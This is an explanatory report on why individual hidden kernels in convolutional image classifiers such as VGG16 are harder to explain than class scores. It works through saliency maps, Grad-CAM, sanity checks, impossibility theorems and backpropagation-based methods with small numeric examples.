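# Interpreting individual convolutional kernels: why a hidden kernel is harder to explain than a class score

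## What is a convolutional kernel, and what would it mean to explain one?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly for images. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Its basic part is the kernel, or filter, a small block of weights that slides over the input. At each position, the kernel produces one number measuring how strongly the input there matches a pattern. LeCun and colleagues introduced such networks in 1989 to classify handwritten digits. The design drew on Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of cells in the cat's visual system that respond to one orientation in one small part of the scene (Yu, Yang and colleagues, *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014).

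Convolutional networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012. That year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, later nicknamed AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the ImageNet competition, its top five guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

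Training produces the kernels in a network, thousands at a time, without anyone writing them by hand. The kernels have no labels, so anyone who wants to know what a particular one responds to has to investigate it.

### One convolution by hand

This example uses greyscale patches three pixels wide and three high, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Below are a kernel $K$ of the same size, a patch $A$ that goes from dark to light, and its mirror image $B$.

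$$
K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Applying the kernel means multiplying each weight by the pixel under it and adding the nine products. On $A$, the right-hand column contributes 1 + 1 + 1 and everything else contributes nothing, so the response is 3. On $B$, the left-hand column contributes −1 three times, so the response is −3. A patch of solid white gives 3 − 3 = 0. The kernel measures how much lighter the right-hand column is than the left, so it detects vertical edges where the image changes from dark to light, going left to right.

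Real networks add a constant to this sum (the bias, zero in this example) and then apply a nonlinearity. AlexNet and most of its successors used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0,x)$, so the 3 stays 3 and the −3 becomes 0. The result is the kernel's activation at that position. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions, however deep, would be equivalent to one larger convolution. But ReLU also loses information, since a light-to-dark edge and a blank wall now both give 0.

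The kernel then moves by one or more pixels, a distance called the stride, and the calculation repeats. The full grid of activations is the kernel's channel, or feature map. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a border of padding around it, one kernel with a stride of one produces 50,176 activations. They all use the same nine weights, so a high activation indicates the same kind of pattern wherever it appears in the channel.

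This toy kernel has two properties that also make real kernels hard to explain. First, its middle column of weights is zero, so the pixels there don't affect the response. If we paint a white line down the middle of $A$, the response is still 3. If we then said the kernel responded to the whole patch, we would be including a line that made no difference. Second, very different patches can produce the same activation. A value of 1 could come from a faint edge with a brightness step of one third, or from a single white pixel in the right-hand column of a black patch.

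### Why later kernels do not read as pictures

The edge kernel's weights are enough to explain it. This is still roughly true in the first layer of a trained network, where the input is the image and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. AlexNet's first layer had 96 kernels of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The three weights at each position can serve as the red, green and blue values of a pixel, so each kernel can be displayed as a small colour picture (after some rescaling, since weights can be negative). A stripe or a patch of colour is often obvious in these pictures.

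From the second layer on, this stops working because the inputs are the previous layer's channels rather than colours. VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a convenient example. It has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, and its kernels are all three positions wide. The paper's channel counts add up to 4,224 kernels. The last column below gives the width of the receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect one position of a channel. These widths come from Yu and colleagues.

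| Layer of VGG16 | Kernels in the layer | Weights per kernel | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (block 1) | 64 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 |
| 2nd (block 1) | 64 | 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 | 5 |
| 7th (end of block 3) | 256 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 40 |
| 13th (end of block 5) | 512 | 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 | 196 |

A kernel in the last block has 512 weights at each position, too many to show as the colour of one pixel. A more serious problem is that each weight applies to a channel from the previous layer. A large positive weight on channel 40 means "more of whatever channel 40 responds to", so explaining the kernel requires explaining that channel first.

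The weights of a hidden kernel can become readable once its inputs have been explained. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They compressed the input channels of a hidden kernel to three and coloured the result. The pictures have neat spatial structure, but it is hard to tell from them alone what the weights do in the network. For a kernel that responds to cars, they first produced an image of what each combination of input channels responds to. They could then see that the kernel's weights favour car windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones.

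Another way to explain a hidden kernel is to multiply the weights of successive layers together, all the way back to the pixels. Voss and colleagues use a version of this method and describe a case where it misleads. Some kernels in InceptionV1 detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture at a given spot therefore excites such a kernel along one route through the network and inhibits it along another. Multiplying the weights while ignoring the nonlinearities between layers cancels the two effects, so fine texture appears to have no influence on the kernel, even though the kernel depends heavily on it.

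The growth of the receptive field makes matters worse. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width from the kernel width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ of each layer:

$$
r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)
$$

Two layers of width 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. VGG16 also has pooling layers between its blocks, which keep only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 square. This halves the width of the grid and doubles the number of pixels that each later layer adds to the receptive field. Each convolution in the last block adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, so the receptive field grows from 132 pixels at the block's first layer to 196 at its third, the thirteenth convolutional layer in the network. The input is 224 × 224 pixels, so a single activation in that layer can depend on about three quarters of the picture's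 area.

The pixels in a kernel's receptive field do not all influence its output equally. If two kernels of width 3 are stacked in one dimension, with all weights equal to 1, the five input pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the output, so the middle pixel counts three times as much as those at the ends. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) proved that this pattern of influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number itself. The region with significant influence, called the effective receptive field, is therefore a shrinking fraction of the theoretical one. The proof assumes simplified networks with uniform or random weights, and the paper also reports that the effective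 field expands during training. The effective field of a particular trained kernel therefore has to be measured, because the theoretical field only rules out the pixels that lie outside it.

### Three questions about one kernel

Suppose kernel 300 in the last block of VGG16 activates strongly on a photograph of a dog carrying a tennis ball. Researchers often collect the images that activate a kernel most. Suppose that for this kernel, those images also show dogs with tennis balls. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpreting these networks, uses the same pair of objects to point out that such images don't reveal whether the kernel is responding to the dog, the ball, or both.

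Suppose we already knew what an imaginary kernel, kernel 300, responds to and how the network uses it, though no researcher starts out knowing either. The kernel responds to round yellow objects, to lemons as much as tennis balls, but not to dogs. Later layers use its activation mainly to raise the network's score for "golden retriever", because the retrievers in the training photographs often had a ball.

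"What does kernel 300 respond to?" can then mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

*What in this image caused this activation?* The ball's colour and outline did. One could check by repainting the ball grey and seeing whether the activation drops. But studying this photograph would not show that the kernel also responds to lemons, because there are no lemons in it.

Over all images, the kernel responds to round yellow objects. This general description doesn't fully explain its activation on a particular image. If a photograph shows a lemon and a tennis ball side by side in the same receptive field, we can't tell from the description which object produced the activation, or how much each contributed.

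The network uses kernel 300's response to raise the score for golden retrievers. Nothing about the kernel's inputs could reveal this, because the weights that determine it sit in later layers and play no part in computing the activation. Two kernels could produce identical channels on every image while the next layer gives one a positive weight and the other a negative one. The neurons that receive a unit's output are called its projective field, which *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) discusses alongside the receptive field. Knowing how a kernel affects the score doesn't reveal what it detects, either. If switching kernel 300 off lowers the retriever score, that shows the kernel matters for retrievers, but the natural guess that it detects some part of a dog is wrong.

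The literature makes some of these distinctions, though not always in the same way. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern the network's prediction on one input, from global ones, which concern the network as a whole. Explanations of groups of similar inputs fall in between. The survey separately distinguishes methods that assign credit to parts of the input from methods that try to make sense of hidden neurons.

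Most of the standard methods were developed to explain class scores, not kernels like kernel 300. VGG16 computes 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for each labelled class, and its last step turns them into probabilities. Each score has a name that people chose in advance, such as "golden retriever", whereas kernel 300 is identified only by an index.

Saliency maps and activation maximisation are the two families of method most relevant to the rest of this report. A saliency map marks how much each part of one input image contributed to a chosen number in the network. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. Researchers have applied both to hidden kernels. A saliency map can then help explain what caused one activation, while activation maximisation finds one extreme of the kernel's behaviour over all images. When applied to the kernel's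 own activation, neither method addresses how the rest of the network uses that activation.

### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, say the patterns these methods find "may not be specific or comprehensive enough", and these are separate faults.

An explanation is specific if it leaves out the features to which the kernel does not respond. "Dogs with tennis balls" is not specific for kernel 300, because the kernel does not respond to the dog. A sharper saliency map would exclude the dog, which occupies different pixels from the ball, but it would not separate the ball's own features. The yellow, the round outline, the felt texture and the white seam all lie in the same small region, so even a tight mask around that region includes all of them. Zhuang and colleagues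 show the same problem in VGG16. They gave the network a picture containing nearly every colour, and the regions that activated the 16th kernel of the first layer included several colours. Their own method, which alters the picture while holding the kernel's activation steady, indicated that only green was responsible.

An explanation is complete if it covers every feature the kernel responds to. "Tennis balls" is specific for kernel 300, but it omits the lemons. Zhuang and colleagues point out that many patterns a method doesn't find, perhaps an unlimited number, could activate the same unit. Completeness also depends on the activation level someone chooses as a cut-off. If a lemon gives an activation of 9 and a sunflower gives 0.2, it is not obvious that the description should include the sunflower.

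An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. "Something in the receptive field" is a complete but useless explanation of any kernel. The edge kernel responds to the amount by which the right-hand column is lighter than the left, and this explanation has both properties. It leaves out the middle column, covers every patch with a positive response, and predicts the value of that response. Reading the nine weights was enough to establish it. For kernel 300, the evidence has to come largely from images, and no finite collection of images can rule out a pattern that nobody thought to include.

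## What makes a class score easier to explain than a hidden kernel?

Two standard saliency methods, the gradient map and Grad-CAM, accept any number in the network as their target, so they are no harder to run on a hidden kernel than on a class score. But it is easier to judge whether the map is right for a class score, because there is usually something to compare it with.

### The gradient of a class score

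Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. Suppose the score for class $c$ were just a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$
S_c(I)=w_c^{T}I+b_c
$$

Here $I$ is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds a weight for each value, and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of a weight would show how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network's score is much more complicated, but in the neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

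$$
S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}
$$

The new $w$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. Computing it takes one forward pass of the image through the network and one backward pass from the score to the pixels. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights. Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, which gives one brightness per pixel.

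The gradient was computed for the raw class score rather than the probability, because the probability of "golden retriever" also rises when the scores of other classes fall. The probability's gradient would therefore mix evidence for retrievers with evidence against other classes.

A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. In the weighted sum above, a black pixel has the value 0 and adds nothing to the score, but it is bright in the map if its weight is large. Some later methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a blank baseline to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

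### Grad-CAM by hand

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that pixel-level gradient pictures look nearly the same whichever class one asks about. Their method stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer and uses that layer's channels to draw the map. With $y^c$ for the class score, $A^k$ for channel $k$ and $Z$ for the number of positions in a channel, the formulas are:

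$$
\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad
L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)
$$

Take a layer with only two channels, each two positions wide and two high:

$$
A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\quad
\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\quad
\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}
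$$

The four gradients of the first channel average 2, and those of the second average −1. These averages are the channels' weights, so the map is:

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\,(2A^1-A^2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\0&-4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

When this map is stretched to the size of the image, it highlights the top half, especially the top left. The ReLU removes the −4 because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence in favour of the class. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the same calculation combines 512 channels into a 14 × 14 map, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square of the image.

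Averaging the gradients loses information. In the first channel, the score is three times as sensitive to the top-right activation as to the top-left one, yet both get a weight of 2. Averaging the gradients loses no information in networks that compute the class scores directly from each channel's average activation, because all the gradients in a channel are then equal. An earlier method, class activation mapping, worked only on such networks, and Grad-CAM extends it to others, including VGG16.

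The map's top-left cell is bright because channel 1 is active there and the class score rises with channel 1. Grad-CAM takes $A^1$ as given, so it doesn't explain why channel 1 is active. If channel 1 belonged to kernel 300, the imaginary kernel that responds to round yellow objects, the map for "golden retriever" would light up over the tennis ball, but it wouldn't show whether the colour or the outline was responsible. Selvaraju and colleagues mention that the target could be any activation in the network, but if the target were kernel 300 itself, the map would be a weighted sum of the previous layer's 512 channels, which are just as unexplained.

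### What it takes to check a map

The ImageNet localisation challenge requires entrants to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Simonyan and colleagues, and later Selvaraju and colleagues, tested their maps on this task. Almost everything the test needs comes from the labels or the people who annotated the images, and a hidden kernel has no labels or annotators.

The entrant knows which output number stands for golden retrievers because the labels fixed that before training. Simonyan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on a network trained without labels, where the researchers needed a separate set of annotated images to find out which neuron matched which class. Kernel 300 has no assigned meaning, so nobody can say in advance what its map should show.

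People also labelled which photographs contain a retriever, independently of the network. The images that most activate kernel 300 cannot replace these labelled photographs, because they are selected using the same activations that need explaining.

A class score is one number per image. Kernel 300 produces a channel of 14 × 14 = 196 activations, so someone has to choose whether to explain one position, the average or the maximum. This choice can change the explanation. In a photograph with a lemon in one corner and a tennis ball in the opposite corner, a map for the strongest position might show only the ball, while a map for the average would show both.

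To turn a map into a box, Simonyan and colleagues treated the most salient 5% of pixels as object and the least salient 30% as background. Because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of the object, they then used the colours of these two groups to assign the remaining pixels to object or background. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Both methods produced boxes that could be compared with ones drawn by people. No such boxes exist for kernel 300, and a researcher could use those drawn around tennis balls only after guessing that the kernel responds to tennis balls.

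Finally, classes compete, so if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map should move from the cat to the dog when the class being explained changes from "cat" to "dog". Hidden kernels in the same layer need not respond to different things. Two kernels might both respond to yellow, and then identical maps for them would both be correct.

These are the main results of the tests that rely on boxes and competing classes:

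| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet localisation with VGG16, one guess | Right class and right box | Error of 61.1% with the gradient map, 56.5% with Grad-CAM |
| Pointing game, with an option to reject absent classes | The map's brightest point falls on the named object, or the map is too faint when the object is absent | Grad-CAM 70.6%, an earlier method 60.3% |
| People shown a map for one of two objects in a photograph | They name the object that the map is for | 61.2% for Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation, 44.4% for guided backpropagation alone |

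All of these figures come from Selvaraju and colleagues. The localisation errors overstate how often the maps failed, because they include the 30.4% of images that VGG16 misclassified. Grad-CAM's box was wrong on about another 26% of the images, where the class was right, and the gradient's on about 31%. Guided backpropagation, in the last row, is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. People who saw only its pictures did worse than they would have by guessing between the two objects.

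Tests of this kind are still standard. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the pointing game and measures how much of a map falls within the object's exact outline. It contrasts this map with a second one for another class chosen at random.

But the tests measure whether a map covers the object, and the network might be using something else. In the example from the previous section, the retriever score depends partly on tennis balls, so an accurate map for "golden retriever" would highlight a ball lying on the grass, outside the dog's box, and score worse for it. Conversely, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the animals still highlighted them. The paper rightly presents this as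 robustness, but it also means that a map can be well placed even when the network gives the animal almost no probability.

### A label names the target, not the features

We can know that an output stands for "nurse" without knowing how the network recognises nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more general test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to tell men from women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, while keeping its size the same, accuracy on the general test rose to 90%.

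The map was useful here because a person could guess from the highlighted region what the network had found there. The map alone could not confirm the guess, because a highlighted face could mean the network had responded to hair length, make-up or a beard. The tennis ball's colour and outline posed the same problem, which Zhuang and colleagues raise for class maps as well as for kernels.

A full explanation of the "nurse" score would have to include what the hidden kernels respond to and how the network combines them, so it can't be easier than explaining the kernels themselves. It is easier, though, to find a partial explanation of the class score and check that it points at the right object.

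### Does the map depend on the network at all?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a trained network or training data. A map that only traces the outline of a bird will look convincing when the network's answer is "bird", even if the network had no influence on the map.

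Two tests check whether a map reflects what the network learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the class scores and working down towards the pixels, and compares each new map with the original. A variant randomises only one layer at a time. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The tested networks included Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

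Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed under random weights and still covered most of the digit when the labels were shuffled. Integrated gradients was harder to judge because the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, while the map's positive and negative values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. A map of absolute values alone would not have shown this scrambling.

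A gradient map can trace edges even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a very small network that has one 3 × 3 kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the kernel weights that act on it at positions where the ReLU is on. In an even region, the ReLU is either on at all neighbouring positions or off at all of them, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. The gradient changes where the ReLU switches between on and off, which tends to happen at an edge. This network's output is the total of a single channel, so the result applies directly to kernels as well as to class scores.

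Two replies disputed how much the tests establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps from a trained and an untrained network could both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be correct. They built tasks where the correct map would differ from the untrained network's. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained the network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, as did the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

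Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noisy methods score well on the randomisation test without explaining anything. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. The paper also compares the randomisation test with one that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the network's score drops where the map predicted. On that second test, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking under randomisation.

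Binder and colleagues randomised VGG16 from its twelfth layer up and looked at maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer. The outline of a fish stayed prominent and the surface of a lake stayed blank. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake, no weights above them can make the score depend on it, so a correct map has to leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. They then made maps for the total activation at the twelfth layer instead of a class score and found much the same blank areas. A class map therefore partly shows where a layer of unexplained kernels is active.

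Neither reply defends maps that ignore the network, and both leave the original test useful as a warning sign. But the test can't be used to rank methods, because a method can fail it for harmless reasons or pass it by being noisy.

Researchers still test saliency maps by randomizing a network's layers. *AgroVisNet* (2026), about a network that diagnoses plant diseases from leaves, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform when the top layers were randomized. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this shows that the maps depend on those layers, but not that the highlighted part of the leaf led to the diagnosis. The paper also tests 200 images by deleting or inserting pixels in order of saliency and tracking the network's confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that the results of such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered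 patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one. It also describes a benchmark that removed the most salient pixels and retrained the network, in which several methods did about as well as a random ranking. Later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such comparisons. So as of September 2026, researchers had no agreed test of whether a class map is faithful, even with labels and bounding boxes to help.

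### The impossibility theorems

Better testing may not make some of these methods reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the numbers assigned to the input features add up to the difference between the score for this image and the score for a baseline, such as a black image. Linearity means that when features do not interact, each gets the number it would get if it were considered alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

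The problem arises even in an image with one pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. In one network, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and keeps rising after that. In another, the score rises from 0 to 2 at a brightness of 0.25, then falls steadily to 1 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Both networks give 1 for the image and 0 for the baseline, so any method with the first property must assign the pixel 1 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score in the first network and lowers it in the second. The plain gradient captures this difference, since it is 2 in the first network and −4 in the second.

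The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the score behaves when one feature changes near the image, and decides only from the attributions. For each behaviour, take the user's lowest success rate over all networks that behave that way. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The theorem requires the set of possible networks to include functions made of a few linear pieces, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent. It doesn't cover linear models, where most methods give the right answer, or the plain gradient when the change is small enough.

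Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since a worst case over all possible networks may not reflect the ones people actually train. For each of three image datasets, they trained ten convolutional networks, then varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the attributions could predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel. On images, every method, including the plain gradient, performed close to random guessing. This is a harsh test because people usually read a saliency map by region, not by single pixel.

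The proof doesn't use labels, and the activation of a kernel deep in a ReLU network is also a function made of straight pieces. The limit should therefore apply to deep kernels much as it does to class scores. The paper's remedy, which is to change the feature and run the network again to see what happens, also applies to kernels. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known bound on how steeply the score can change. Repainting kernel 300's tennis ball grey is a version of the same test that takes little computation and doesn't require a label.

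*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is the closest to a reply. It describes the theorem as a result about complex models and argues that a more worrying failure occurs in very simple functions when features are correlated. It proposes assigning credit to groups of features, which suits images because neighbouring pixels usually change together. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for giving no clear way forward. That seems a little unfair, since they propose querying the model directly, although 20,000 runs for ten pixels is not very practical.

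*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its examples are linear and tree-based models, so it is unclear how much this matters for images. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, agreement between methods built on those axioms is weak evidence that any of them is right.

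### Kernels that are simpler than any class score

Near the input, a kernel is easier to explain than a class score. Before its ReLU, a first-layer kernel computes a weighted sum of pixels, the easy case that Simonyan and colleagues started from. Its gradient equals its weights for every image, so a saliency map of the edge kernel from the previous section would show its nine weights, or their absolute values if the map drops the signs. The impossibility theorem does not apply to it either.

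No class score in VGG16 is that simple, because each one depends on all thirteen convolutional layers. A hidden kernel is therefore harder to explain than a class score only when it is so deep that its weights no longer describe a pattern of pixels. Kernel 300 is in the last convolutional layer, so its activation is nearly as complicated a function of the image as the retriever score, but it has no label to check an explanation against.

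## What do saliency methods show when they are aimed at a single kernel?

Most saliency methods explain a single number, so anyone who aims one at kernel 300 first has to reduce its 196 activations to one.

### Which number to explain

To get a single number to explain, we usually take the kernel's activation at one position, its maximum or its sum. The saliency map for one position can't extend beyond that position's receptive field, which is 196 pixels wide for kernel 300. The same limit applies to the maximum, since it depends only on the most active position in each image, but that position differs between images. Every active position contributes to the sum, and its gradient map, before any absolute values are taken, is the total of the maps for the separate positions. The average gives the same map as the sum, only fainter.

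The choice between maximum and summed activation matters even more when we use it to rank images. Suppose a photograph of a tennis ball gives an activation of 9 at one position and 0 everywhere else, while a photograph of a field of sunflowers gives 0.2 at 100 positions. The tennis ball ranks higher by maximum (9 to 0.2), but the sunflowers rank higher by sum (20 to 9), even though nothing in that photograph activates the kernel strongly.

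Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out another problem with sums. A channel can have negative values before the ReLU, so an image can get a low total if one region excites the kernel and another inhibits it. They cite earlier work in which the sum found better examples for simple patterns and the maximum did so for complex ones.

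### Enlarging the channel

The simplest method, which avoids the choice, is to stretch the 14 × 14 channel to the size of the image and lay it on top, so that bright squares mark where the kernel was active.

Each square is 16 pixels wide, but the activation it shows can depend on a region about twelve times as wide, called the receptive field. The square marks roughly the centre of that region, so if a tennis ball lies off-centre in it, the brightest square could fall on the grass beside the ball. Finding the pixels that influenced the activation requires tracing it back through the network.

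### Four ways back to the pixels

The plain gradient is one way of doing this. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation are three others.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced deconvolution as a way to examine trained networks. They keep one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and work back towards the image. Each layer takes up to three steps:

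1. *Unpool.* During the forward pass, they record where each pooling layer found its largest activation. Each value now goes back to that recorded position, called a switch.
2. *Rectify.* Negative values become zero.
3. *Filter.* The layer's own weights, applied in reverse, carry the values down to the layer below.

The gradient's backward pass uses the same weights but treats a ReLU differently. It blocks the signal wherever the ReLU was off during the forward pass and lets negative signals through elsewhere. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It applies both blocks, so a signal gets through only if the ReLU was on and the signal is positive.

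Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the activation itself and divides it among the units below. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and reaches unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to that unit's sum $z_j$. It then receives the same proportion of the unit's relevance $R_j$:

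$$
R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}
$$

We can run all four methods by hand on a small network. The image has two pixels, with values of 3 on the left and 1 on the right. Three hidden units feed the kernel we want to explain, and there are no biases or pooling layers.

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Weight in the kernel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
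| A | left + right = 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | right = 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| C | right − left = −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The kernel's activation is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5. For the first three methods, the signals reaching A, B and C from above are the weights 2, −3 and 1. The gradient blocks C because C was off, deconvolution blocks B because B's signal is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks both.

| Method | Passed on by A, B, C | Left pixel | Right pixel |
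|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −3, 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Deconvolution | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP | 8, −3, 0 | 6 | −1 |

In the last row, the left pixel supplied three quarters of A's sum, so it gets 6 of A's 8 and the right pixel gets 2. The right pixel also takes all of B's −3, which leaves it with −1. The two pixels' relevances add up to 5, the activation we started with.

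We can check these answers by changing the pixels. Raising the right pixel from 1 to 2 lowers the activation from 5 to 4, as the gradient predicts. Yet deconvolution makes the right pixel brighter than the left, and guided backpropagation gives both pixels the same value. Both methods ignore B, the unit through which the right pixel lowers the kernel's activation, and deconvolution also counts C, which is off for this image.

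LRP does better but isn't exact. Setting the right pixel to 0 raises the activation to 6, which agrees with its relevance of −1. Setting the left pixel to 0 lowers the activation by 5, although its relevance is 6, because C then switches on. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP's basic rule always gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, so like the gradient it doesn't account for units that would switch on or off.

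The basic rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's two inputs contribute 100 and −99, their sum is 1, so the rule passes 100 times the unit's relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. A common remedy moves the denominator away from zero by a constant. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a constant of 1 in the final layer of its networks. In the example above, this would halve both shares but also lose half of the unit's relevance. Researchers often use different rules in different layers, so the same kernel can have several LRP maps.

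In the small example, the deconvolution row would be the same for any image, since it uses only the weights. In a real network, the image affects the result through the pooling switches. Springenberg and colleagues tested deconvolution without switches on an ImageNet classifier with twelve convolutional layers and no pooling. It produced clear patterns for kernels in the first three layers but no recognisable structure for those in higher layers. They think this is because higher kernels respond to many variations of a pattern, so no single picture can represent them. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without switches.

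### The map gives a place, not a feature

These maps can correct a wrong first guess about a kernel. Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined and traced each back to the pixels. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed grass in the background of each.

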